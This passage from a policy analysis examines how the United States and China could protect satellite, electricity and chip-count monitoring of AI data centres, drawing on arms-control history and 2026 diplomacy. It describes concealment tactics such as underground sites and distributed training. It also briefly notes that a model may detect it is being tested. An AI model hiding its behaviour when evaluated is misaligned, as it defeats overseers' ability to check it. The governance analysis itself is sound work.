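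American companies also build data centres abroad, in countries that may not have joined the agreement. SALT II addressed this kind of problem with a general promise not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states". Parties to an AI agreement could extend the ban on concealment to sites that their companies own or rent in other countries.

### How much one obstruction can matter

Suppose that a government searches for a rival's hidden data centres in three ways. Satellites find 80% of them, electricity records 30% and whistleblowers 20%. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the methods are independent, so that one method's failure to find a site says nothing about whether another will find it. A site stays hidden only if all three miss it, so together they find

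1 − (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 88.8%.

Now suppose that the rival covers its cooling equipment and builds underground, which cuts the satellites' rate to 20%. The total falls to

1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 55.2%.

Out of 100 hidden sites, the government would now miss about 45 instead of 11. Losing the electricity records entirely would have raised the original number missed only to 16, and losing the whistleblowers only to 14. The parties should therefore take the most care in defining what counts as obstructing their best method.

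Real methods tend to miss the same sites, so they are not independent. Scher and colleagues rate both satellites and power monitoring as very useful for international verification at cluster sizes of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. At 1,000, they rate satellites as only somewhat useful and power monitoring as not useful. A state that builds underground will probably also generate its own power and choose its staff carefully. Methods can also depend on each other. For example, a request for electricity records may need an address from a satellite image.

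In the worst case, the weaker methods would find only sites that the strongest method also found. The total would then be 80% before the obstruction and 30% after it, instead of 88.8% and 55.2%. The parties can reduce this overlap by protecting methods that fail for different reasons. Baker and colleagues contrast whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip with methods that struggle to find well-hidden sites. Such programmes and records would probably add more to satellites than another kind of camera would.

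### What a party could do about it

States usually start by asking for an explanation in private. The joint commission under the ABM Treaty handled such requests, and SALT II added unintended concealment to its duties. According to a 1983 newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, the commission settled "a host of charges" from both sides in secret, and former members thought the secrecy was essential. That month, the Reagan administration had instead leaked some of its complaints.

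The commission met twice a year, which would be too slow for AI, since a developer could finish a three-month training run between meetings. Under the draft agreement, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself.

In the draft's later steps, its executive council can demand more monitoring, make a state give up hardware or call for sanctions. These powers are limited because the council acts only by consensus and at first has only two members, the United States and China. Either could block a finding against itself, or even an inspection of its own sites.

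The draft also allows a party acting alone to use cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort, if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of certain articles. Article X is not one of them, so jamming a satellite would not justify an attack. Hiding a large cluster of chips might, because it breaks the article on declaring them. This distinction seems sensible because a satellite can fail by accident.

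If states agreed to a list of protected methods without also limiting AI, the remedies would be milder. The injured party could ask for the missing information in another form, watch the site more closely by other means, or make its complaint public. It could also withhold similar information. For example, if the other side stopped sending electricity reports, it could stop sending its own, which would be proportionate and easy to reverse. Jamming a satellite in return would be dangerous and would leave both sides with less information.

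Obstruction can be a warning even if nobody ever learns what it hid. The less often states obstruct monitoring for innocent reasons, the stronger the warning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival has a secret project, and that a state with such a project would obstruct monitoring half the time. Obstruction would raise the chance of a secret project only to about 12% if states without one obstructed monitoring 40% of the time, but to about 53% if they did so 5% of the time.

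Iraq's refusals in the 1990s were closer to the first case, because Saddam Hussein had reasons to keep inspectors out of his palaces whether or not they contained weapons. Clear rules would bring AI monitoring closer to the second case. If the rules allowed a state to protect a site from attack or change its cooling system, it would have few innocent reasons to obstruct monitoring.

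## How could the list stay useful as AI changes?

A protected method can lose its value without anyone obstructing it. Satellites can reliably recognise AI data centres only above roughly 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. If dangerous AI needs less computing power than that in a few years, both sides could fail to detect it even if they kept every promise on the list.

### How fast the computing requirement falls

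Better algorithms and training data reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a project that needs N₀ chips today will need only N chips after

t = ln(N₀/N) / ln r years.

At r = 3, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need 10,000 after 2.1 years, which is about the size at which satellites can no longer detect it. After 4.2 years it would need 1,000, and its cooling equipment would look similar to a hotel's.

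The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, which counted only pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold, also from a 2024 study. Newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the requirement falls about tenfold a year once later training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, studied the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the requirement fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year in that period, and forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year.

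| Yearly fall in computing needed | Where the figure comes from | From 100,000 to 10,000 | From 100,000 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's interval | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | The 2024 study | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | 9 months | 18 months |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's interval | 7 months | 14 months |

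No single row deserves much weight. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used and benchmarks go out of date quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) still found that estimates differed by a factor of about ten.

The table also leaves out improvements in chips. At the efficiency that Epoch projects for early 2028, a site could hold about 38,000 H100-equivalents and draw only 10 megawatts. A project that needed 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only 38,000 in under 11 months at the threefold rate and in about five months at the tenfold rate.

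However, a small hidden project might not get the full benefit. Gundlach and colleagues found that some innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. If most progress is of this kind, a project that relies on it to make do with smaller training runs would lose some of the benefit.

Better data has the opposite effect, because a small team can get it from others. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and needed 3% of the computing. A hidden team could use the same technique on a rival's public model, but only after the rival had built it.

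The estimates describe how quickly others can catch up with an existing capability, but the largest training runs have also been growing about fivefold a year, so the leading developers' sites should stay easy to see. A list built around satellites would therefore keep much of its value for states that want warning of new frontier capabilities. It would lose value much sooner for states that want to enforce a fixed limit on training compute. At the tenfold rate, a model trained two years from now with the draft treaty's maximum of 10²⁴ operations would match one trained today with 10²⁶.

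### Many small sites, new factories and automated research

A developer could also avoid large sites by spreading a training run over many small ones. Training normally needs very fast connections between chips, but with a method called DiLoCo, each site trains by itself for up to 500 steps before exchanging updates with the others, which cuts the bandwidth needed to about a five-hundredth. Splitting the run also makes it less efficient. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power.

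If that penalty keeps growing at the same rate, a run spread over 100 sites would need about 2.5 times as much computing as a run at one site. A government that cared about secrecy might accept that, but it would also have to hide 100 sites. If each site had a 2% chance of discovery, independently of the rest, the chance that a rival would find at least one would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Even then, a rival that found one site with 1,000 chips would have little reason to think the site was part of a larger run.

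At the end of 2025, the largest training runs by small groups working over the public internet used about a thousandth of the computing of frontier models. Their runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, fast enough to catch up in five and a half years if nothing changed, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers could gather enough chips this decade. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A government could connect smaller sites in the same way, without depending on volunteers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

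Chip tracking relies on few companies being able to make frontier chips, so it is most at risk from new factories. If China made most of its own chips, a monitor would need access to Chinese factories to count them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory would remain easier to find than the data centres it supplied, even if smaller clusters became dangerous. Less efficient chips would also partly compensate, because they need more power for the same computing and so are easier to detect. At the Horinger site's ratio of computing to power, 10 megawatts of Huawei chips provide only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. That advantage would disappear as Chinese chips improved.

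AI that does research in place of people would leave fewer staff to watch or interview, and it could also speed up everything in the table. Tadepalli models a laboratory with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and asks whether progress could accelerate by itself. This requires AI to become capable of more research tasks and each chip to do more research, and if either improves too slowly, it holds back the other. Progress accelerates in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves.

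Tadepalli leaves out the computing that experiments need. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI chooses experiments, suggests that this constraint may loosen too, because better-chosen experiments get more progress from the same chips. But Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that the difficulty of dividing research among millions of AI workers could delay an explosion. If efficiency started to improve twice as fast, a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold, and every time in the table would halve.

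A finished model is even harder to monitor, since a model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. *The Closing Window* sorts fifteen developments that make monitoring harder by whether governments could reverse them. It rates progress in algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can prove that every copy of a method or model is gone. The spread of chips and distributed training would be difficult to reverse, but a state that refuses verification could later accept it.

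### How missile-test signals became a treaty duty

Arms controllers have faced changes in technology before, though slower ones. A missile under test sends measurements, such as its acceleration, to the ground by radio. These signals, called telemetry, helped American analysts estimate how much a Soviet missile could carry. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt more of its telemetry. Encryption kept analysts from reading the signals without interfering with the American receivers, so the 1972 promise not to interfere was of little use.

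In 1979 SALT II banned encrypting telemetry only when doing so impeded verification. The United States could hardly prove that it did without explaining which measurements it needed and how it used them. The dispute continued, and encrypted telemetry was one of the violations President Reagan cited when he abandoned the treaty's limits in 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

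START I, signed twelve years later in 1991, replaced that vague limit on encryption with a clear duty to share data. Each side had to take measurements during every flight test, broadcast them unencrypted with limited exceptions, and hand over the tapes and the data needed to interpret them.

The new rules also needed upkeep. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol* lists the playback machines by make and model number, which were bound to go out of date. The department's *START Treaty Annex 2 to the Telemetry Protocol* allowed for this by letting each side switch from magnetic tape to other media. The treaty's commission handled many of the details, and the US Defense Department's list of the commission's agreements includes one on training and spare parts for the telemetry equipment.

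The arrangement ended for political reasons before changes in technology could end it. Russia resisted sharing telemetry in the New START talks, and the 2010 treaty required data on only a few launches a year. In June 2023 the United States stopped providing even that data in response to Russia's suspension of the treaty, Inside Defense reported.

### Open Skies and the end of film

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, came closer than any other agreement to a list of protected methods. It allowed observation flights to carry photographic cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and radar, but limited the detail each could show. Photographs could show details as small as 30 centimetres, infrared images 50 centimetres and radar images 3 metres. Members inspected one another's aircraft and cameras before the flights, and any member could buy copies of the pictures.

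The first flights used film. As digital cameras replaced it, the treaty's consultative commission, in which every member had a veto, had to agree on new technical rules. The change was manageable because the treaty limited how much detail a picture could show, and a digital camera with a resolution of 30 centimetres revealed roughly what a film camera did.

Digital cameras still caused trouble. American commanders objected in 2016 that the cameras would help Russia collect intelligence over the United States. In September 2018 the American delegation refused to approve a new Russian aircraft with digital sensors, then changed its mind a few weeks later. The refusal came at the last stage, after years of technical work, and had as much to do with general distrust of Russia as with the cameras.

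The resolution limits made the flights acceptable, but they stayed the same while other technology improved. By 2014 a commercial satellite could take pictures almost as sharp as the treaty allowed, so the flights were less useful to any government that could buy such images. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

### What the commissions could settle

Most of these adjustments went through consultative commissions, in which diplomats, officers and technical experts from each side met in private. START I's commission met several times a year and could hold a special session whenever either side asked. After the Soviet Union broke up, the treaty had five parties instead of two, which slowed agreement. The US State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Agreements* describes a procedure for speeding it up. A party that had not signed one of the commission's agreements had 30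 days to accept it or explain its objections in writing.

The commissions handled technical questions well when neither government wanted a political fight over them. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, blame the collapse of the INF Treaty partly on the parties' failure to use its commission fully. Once the accusations were public, each side stuck to its position. It is hard to say whether more meetings would have saved the treaty, since by then each side may have preferred to be free of it.

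A commission also can't act if one side stays away. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia last met for a session of New START's commission in October 2021, more than a year before it suspended the treaty. In the same situation, a list of AI monitoring methods that only a commission could update would have stopped changing then. At the tenfold rate, the computing needed for a given capability would have fallen more than tenfold by the time Russia suspended the treaty.

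### Four ways to write the list

The parties could choose among four designs, or combine them.

| Design | Example | Strength | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Camera satellites, and electricity records for sites above 10 megawatts | Each side knows what it has promised | It goes out of date, and changing it means negotiating again |
| Definition by function | Any lawful sensor that measures a data centre's heat from outside the country | It covers new tools automatically | The parties disagree about which tools fit |
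| Standing technical body | American and Chinese experts who meet every month to revise the list | It can respond to changes that nobody predicted | Either side can veto a change or stop attending |
| Automatic additions | Power sensors at large sites once any model passes an agreed test | Nobody can block the addition when it matters most | Someone has to report the trigger honestly, and it may be the wrong trigger |

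The 1972 treaties defined the protected satellites by function, which left "national technical means" vague. SALT II combined a definition with a list. *1979 SALT II* (1979) names the heavy bombers that each side already had and adds any future type that could do the same job at least as well. The two governments left the exact criteria for future bombers to their commission. They still argued about the Soviet Backfire, which some Americans thought could reach the United States. The Backfire stayed outside the limits, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave separate assurances about its range and rate of production. For AI, a list of named methods would settle the easy cases, and a definition would at least give the parties a starting point for dealing with a new kind of sensor.

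A technical body works best when its proposed changes take effect unless a member objects. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change to the lists of controlled chemicals takes effect if the executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. Even so, members first changed the lists in 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents, about twenty months after someone used one in the English city of Salisbury. That was fast enough for chemical weapons, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that AI changes on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the convention's procedures from 1997 largely still hold.

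Vetoes are worse than delays, since a state may block a change precisely because it would work. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the export-control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members decide by consensus. A body with fewer members has fewer vetoes. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would limit how many parties must agree to modify their proposed treaty, whose training limits could be changed after it took effect. But with only the United States and China on the council, each would still have a veto.

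Automatic additions avoid the veto because states consent to them in advance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a similar approach to inspections, in which unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection without any state having to make an accusation. They point out that governments rarely demand inspections of a state with a powerful patron. Automatic triggers are harder to design for the list, because both sides have to be able to observe them. Test results are hard to rely on, since a developer can keep them secret and the model may detect that it is being tested. The size of a training run is somewhat easier to check, but a fixed threshold would become less useful each year. At the tenfold rate, a developer could stay below a threshold of 10²⁷ operations by waiting a year and getting the same capability from 10²⁶.

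A fixed schedule would be simpler because nobody would have to measure a capability. For example, both sides could agree to declare all sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents and to cut that threshold to a third of its previous level every year unless both agree to stop. It would be about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two, and neither side could block the reductions alone. The schedule could prove too slow, and the threshold would eventually cover universities and hospitals. It would also help only with methods that need cooperation, because lowering the threshold wouldn't enable satellites to detect smaller buildings.

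The best combination probably differs by method. The promise to leave satellites alone can be permanent and broad, because it places little burden on states and new sensors will need the same protection. Thresholds should change on a schedule. That would leave the technical body with tasks such as approving a new model of power sensor, the kind of work that START's commission did well. The parties should also agree that a method stays protected until both want to drop it, so that a deadlock can't remove it from the list.

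### Could AI analysis make up the difference?

AI may improve monitoring as well as undermine it. An AI system can compare every new satellite image of a country with the last one. AI agents can also look up permits, company records and job advertisements for each suspicious building, which now takes human analysts hours.

There is little public evidence of how much this would help. The classifier that missed all four sites below 10 megawatts dates from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. But smaller sites resemble far more ordinary buildings. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the kind of central chiller found in about 180,000 American commercial buildings, or 3% of them. A site with 100 needs only ordinary packaged air conditioning, which about 2.5 million buildings have.

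Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of these buildings and AI agents can then clear 95% of the false alarms using public records. About 90 buildings would remain in the first group, few enough for analysts to examine closely. Almost 1,300 would remain in the second, where a 1% error rate is unrealistic because sites that small have no distinctive features for a classifier to learn. AI might therefore extend satellite monitoring from 10,000 H100-equivalents down to about 1,000, if nobody is hiding the site. That would add about two years at the threefold rate and one year at the tenfold rate.

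After that, better analysis would need better data, such as electricity records or readings from on-site sensors. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether the difficulty with small sites comes from today's methods or from a permanent limit. The watched state could also use AI, either to find buildings that a rival's software overlooks or to produce convincing false records. Analysis may be most useful where data is plentiful, for example in detecting that a known site's power use no longer matches its declared work.

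### The case for agreeing early, and the risk

Several of the losses described above are hard to reverse. *The Closing Window* argues that nobody can say in advance when they will have gone too far, so it recommends acting before there are clear signals. Starting early also produces records that nobody can recreate later. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors had to reconstruct years of past activity to check that its declaration was complete, and Mayhew and colleagues stress how much access that took. Starting to count AI chips now would leave inspectors fewer years to reconstruct. Agreement may also be easier while neither government knows which of them will be ahead and so have more to hide.

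However, the parties might protect the wrong methods. Negotiators tend to regulate what they can already measure, which for AI means large buildings full of chips. If the important research moves to small sites, the list could reassure both governments just when they ought to be worried. It might also encourage the move, since states would spend their concealment money on whatever the list left out. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem. Their system concentrated on the material and facilities that states declared, and Iraq built a secret programme outside it. The programme was discovered in 1991, but states did not agree on broader powers for inspectors until 1997.

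An outdated list would also have defenders, because companies would have paid for the agreed sensors and officials would have built careers on operating them. A state that had found a way around the sensors would have a strong incentive to call them sufficient.

An expiry date would force the parties to review the list, but it has to suit the pace of AI. The 1974 test-ban treaty renews every five years. If the computing needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, it would fall 100,000-fold in that time. A term of one or two years would be more realistic for thresholds and sensors. The promise not to attack satellites should have no expiry date, since both sides would still need the satellites while they argued about the rest.

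## Would the United States and China agree to such a list?

Neither government appears to have said publicly whether it would promise not to obstruct the other's monitoring of AI. But American and Chinese officials discussed AI several times in 2026, and the subjects they chose are some guide to what each might accept.

### What they agreed in 2026

The two governments had started an AI dialogue once before, when officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the dialogue stalled after President Trump returned to office.

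Trump and Xi revived the dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026, but the two sides announced it differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on 19 May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China had presented the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while the United States had issued no parallel statement.

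In September, shortly before Xi visited Washington, American officials proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. During the visit, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, said he understood the channel was already running, according to the Chinese state television report *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026).

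Before the next summit, Bessent said in a speech quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

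None of these agreements covers monitoring. Each government decides what to report through the incident channel. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel includes any means of verification. The Shenzhen understanding would be extremely hard to check from outside, because satellites cannot show whether an officer or a computer chose a target.

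Bessent came closest to the subject in September, when he said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, but he was explaining the incident channel. Fudan's article argues that his emphasis on non-state actors shifted the dialogue from military and intelligence rivalry to a threat both countries share. That shift probably made the talks easier to start, but it left out the rivalry that a promise about monitoring would have to address.

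### The joint paper on verification

Researchers have gone further than their governments. The November paper by Shih and colleagues, which the Safe AI Forum published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, has twelve authors from China and the West. They examine how to turn broad goals for AI governance into "concrete, checkable claims". For example, a monitor might be able to check a statement that a certain site did no training run above a certain size last month, whereas nobody can check a promise to develop AI responsibly.

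Shih and colleagues treat their three approaches as complementary. The closest matches among the methods described earlier are probably inspectors and audits for oversight, cryptographic checks of declared work for proofs, and devices in data centres for infrastructure. All of these methods need the watched state's help.

The paper draws on lessons from past cooperation, but its abstract does not mention satellites, national technical means or non-interference. It calls for research on verification tools that both countries can trust. Doing that research jointly could help address the problem behind the H20 dispute, in which China distrusted a chip's monitoring features because its rival controlled them. The paper is not official policy in either country, and it says that public authorities would have to help find workable arrangements.

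### What each side would expose

The United States reveals far more about its data centres than China does, which is partly why most of the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue are American. Chinese analysts can read the same permits and company statements as Epoch. American analysts have fewer such documents about China, so they depend more on satellites. For monitoring AI, a promise not to interfere with satellites would therefore probably help the United States more than China.

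China has other reasons to want its satellites protected. They watch American ships and bases as well as buildings, so China would lose a great deal if someone blinded them. In 2024 the head of US Space Command told Congress that China had more than 359 intelligence and surveillance satellites, over three times as many as in 2018.

Counting chips would be harder to agree on. The US government licenses sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, so it already has a rough idea of how many China can buy legally. In May, it reportedly approved around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, or up to about 750,000 in total. Each H200 is about as fast as an H100, and together they would have less computing power than OpenAI's Abilene site alone.

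Washington knows less about how many AI chips China makes. Chinese chips accounted for more than 41% of shipments in China's market in 2025, according to Fudan University. A full registry would show American officials whether their export controls were working and which factories to target next. The United States would also have information to hide, such as the number of chips in its secret military programmes, but China could do less with it because China does not control America's chip supply.

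Secrecy laws add to the imbalance. Since 2023, China's counter-espionage law has covered any documents or data that bear on national security and interests. Without Beijing's authorisation, an engineer at a Chinese grid company could be breaking that law by telling an American official how much power a data centre used. American law also punishes people who pass trade secrets to foreign governments. But much of the basic information about American sites is public, because local permits and stock-market rules require companies to disclose it.

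China would gain most from information about unreleased American models. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Beijing worries that American firms could develop powerful cyber tools, deny China access to them and leave Chinese networks exposed. Chinese developers release most of their models for anyone to download, so they probably have less to disclose about unreleased models.

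| Method | What the United States would expose | What China would expose | Who would probably learn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Sites that public records often describe already | Sites with few public records | United States |
| Electricity records | Power use at mostly known sites | Data held by two state-owned grid companies | United States |
| Chip counts | Chips in secret government programmes | Output of Chinese chip factories | United States |
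| Disclosures about unreleased models | The strongest models of the leading laboratories | Fewer secrets, since most models are open | China |

Most methods of monitoring buildings and chips favour the United States, so China would have reason to ask for disclosures about models in return. American companies would resist, since details of their models are among their most valuable secrets.

Each government's interest also depends on how far ahead it thinks it is, because a government that is sure of its lead sees less need for warning. Bessent has said the United States can discuss AI with China because it is in the lead, and in November he said China was "probably many years behind" in chips. But Fudan's article cites March 2026 figures that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular ranking. If Bessent is judging by chips and Beijing by models, both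 may be overconfident, and better monitoring would be more useful than either thinks.

### What Chinese writers ask for

The Fudan article calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. American rules from January 2026 require chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing. The article says this has increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. It predicts that China will keep talking about AI safety but will not build important computing infrastructure on foreign chips that China considers insecure.

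By that test, relations worsened in the autumn. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s as it tried to develop its own chips. China's caution may be due as much to domestic politics as to US policy. Lee describes a contest between Chinese security officials, who distrust American chips, and officials who want AI to develop faster.

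Around the start of September, China Central Television (CCTV) published a post setting two conditions for AI talks, which many observers took as a signal from the government. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes a translation of the post. The first condition was that the two sides distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition. The second was that the United States prove that any rules applied equally to American companies. CCTV also asked why Washington did not first subject firms such as Anthropic to outside audits.

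A list of protected methods that covered Chinese data centres but not American laboratories would fail the second condition. That condition might help negotiators, because a government that asks for audits of a rival's companies will find it awkward to reject audits of its own.

Some Chinese commentary is more eager. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre in Beijing, argues that both governments should move quickly and that they are beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety. But they could agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about who should be allowed to monitor whom.

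### Modest talks or verification now?

MacCarthy and Schonander think talks between the United States and China on AI should avoid anything that resembles arms control. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share how they test for a few dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and serious errors in critical infrastructure. The two governments would not trade concessions or discuss export controls, and they would leave red lines until the talks had built some trust.

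The United States and China have a practical reason to be cautious about negotiating such a list. When they met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical experts, China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Talks about satellites and inspections could easily drift in the same way, because they would involve intelligence agencies on both sides.

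The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly supports limited sharing of information about emerging threats and testing methods. Such exchanges are easier to arrange than monitoring, but they don't show whether a rival is secretly building something dangerous, because a government can explain exactly how it tests its models without saying which models it has.

Many people at AI companies want their governments to be more ambitious. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, which did not specify how to do this. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo argues that verification technology would let both countries slow down without having to take each other's word for it.

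The Center for American Progress argued in September that officials should immediately start discussing how to pace AI development. It proposed an emergency channel, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint presidential statement. Two of these, the channel and a continuing dialogue, now exist in some form. None of the five is a verification programme, although the working group could discuss a Chinese idea for joint testing of dangerous capabilities.

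On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Chinese officials could say the same about the Americans. Neither side can test this belief without a way to see whether the other has slowed down. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact that would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust.

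The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. MacCarthy and Schonander are right that a demand for inspections would probably sink the current talks. But research on monitoring tools doesn't require either government to accept inspections, so it could proceed alongside the talks, as nuclear scientists' work on seismic detection did before the test-ban treaties. Waiting until the two governments trust each other is risky because, as the previous section showed, some methods will become less useful each year.

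### A first step without a treaty

The United States and China could begin by releasing separate statements on the same day, each promising not to obstruct satellite monitoring. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons as a pair of separate statements like these. In their account, each government had its own reasons to keep humans in control of the weapons, and the two negotiated only when and how to say so.

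The September announcements show that such statements can differ without causing trouble. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for the technology. It said the two leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese announcement still used the term "AI".

A statement about satellites would need more careful wording. It might say that:

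- the government will not jam, blind or damage the other country's observation satellites in peacetime;
- if one of its own satellites fails for no known reason, it will ask about the failure through the incident channel before drawing conclusions;
- the statement neither permits nor forbids any other kind of monitoring.

The statement would not have to mention AI, since the same satellites photograph data centres, missile bases and ports. That would help both governments, because each could present the statement as a way to prevent a nuclear crisis. Using a communication channel to report interference also has a good precedent. In 1971, a year before the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems, if such interference could create a risk of nuclear war.

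Lonergan assesses the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other, improve communication and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The satellite statement does well at reducing that risk, because each side would be slower to treat a lost signal as the start of an attack. It also improves communication a little by giving the incident channel a specific use.

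Such a list would do less to reduce opacity, since it would only preserve what each side can already see. Lonergan says that the September arrangements would not slow down AI or change the balance of power, and the same would be true of this list. To learn more about each other, the two governments would have to go further, for example by publishing the locations of their large AI data centres. The United States could go first without revealing much, because so many of its sites are already public.

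The record on satellites gives some reason to doubt that they would agree. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles and invited other countries to do the same. China did not join, and in December it voted against a UN resolution supporting the idea. Chinese officials favoured the treaty banning weapons in space that they had proposed with Russia. They may be equally unwilling to copy an American promise about jamming, so the two governments would have to prepare the statements together.

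States may also show less restraint now than the superpowers did. General David Thompson, then the second-ranking officer in the US Space Force, said in 2021 that China and Russia were regularly using lasers, jammers and cyberattacks against American satellites. The United States has jammers of its own. If Thompson was right, the statement would require states to change their behaviour, not just confirm it, which would make the statement more valuable but harder to get. Both armed forces would also want to keep the option of blinding satellites in a war over Taiwan. The words "in peacetime" would allow for that, but they would make the promise weakest in a crisis, when each side would most need to watch the other.

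A political statement can at least survive a period of poor relations better than regular meetings can. After the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled the two countries' talks on military encounters at sea, and they did not resume until April 2024. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a dialogue modeled on those talks, with the addition of technical officials, industry representatives, and consultations after each incident. Such meetings would be useful, but only while both sides kept attending.

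On this evidence, parallel statements about satellites look possible, though far from certain. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but in Shenzhen Trump had just rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He might still accept a statement that regulates nothing. Agreement on chip counts or inspections seems unlikely while the two governments are fighting over chip exports.

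### Countries that host the data centres

American and Chinese companies also use data centres in countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia. These countries would have to do very little to keep a promise not to obstruct satellites, because foreign satellites already pass over them. If the list also banned concealment, their governments would have to make data centre operators comply.

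Checks on chips and customers would be much more demanding. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be ready in about a year for checking whether exported chips are still where they should be, whether the companies buying or renting them are legitimate, and whether anyone is using them for a prohibited purpose. American officials, exporters or accredited auditors could do the checking. Avellar and Grunewald designed these methods for American export controls but think they could also help monitor an international agreement.

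Suppose a Chinese company rents American chips in Malaysia. Malaysia would have to let someone confirm that the chips were there, and the operator would have to reveal its customer. If only Washington received the results, Beijing would see Malaysia as helping to enforce American restrictions on China. A mutual arrangement would send both governments the same results, including those for American customers. Washington might then object, particularly if the customer was an American agency or military contractor.

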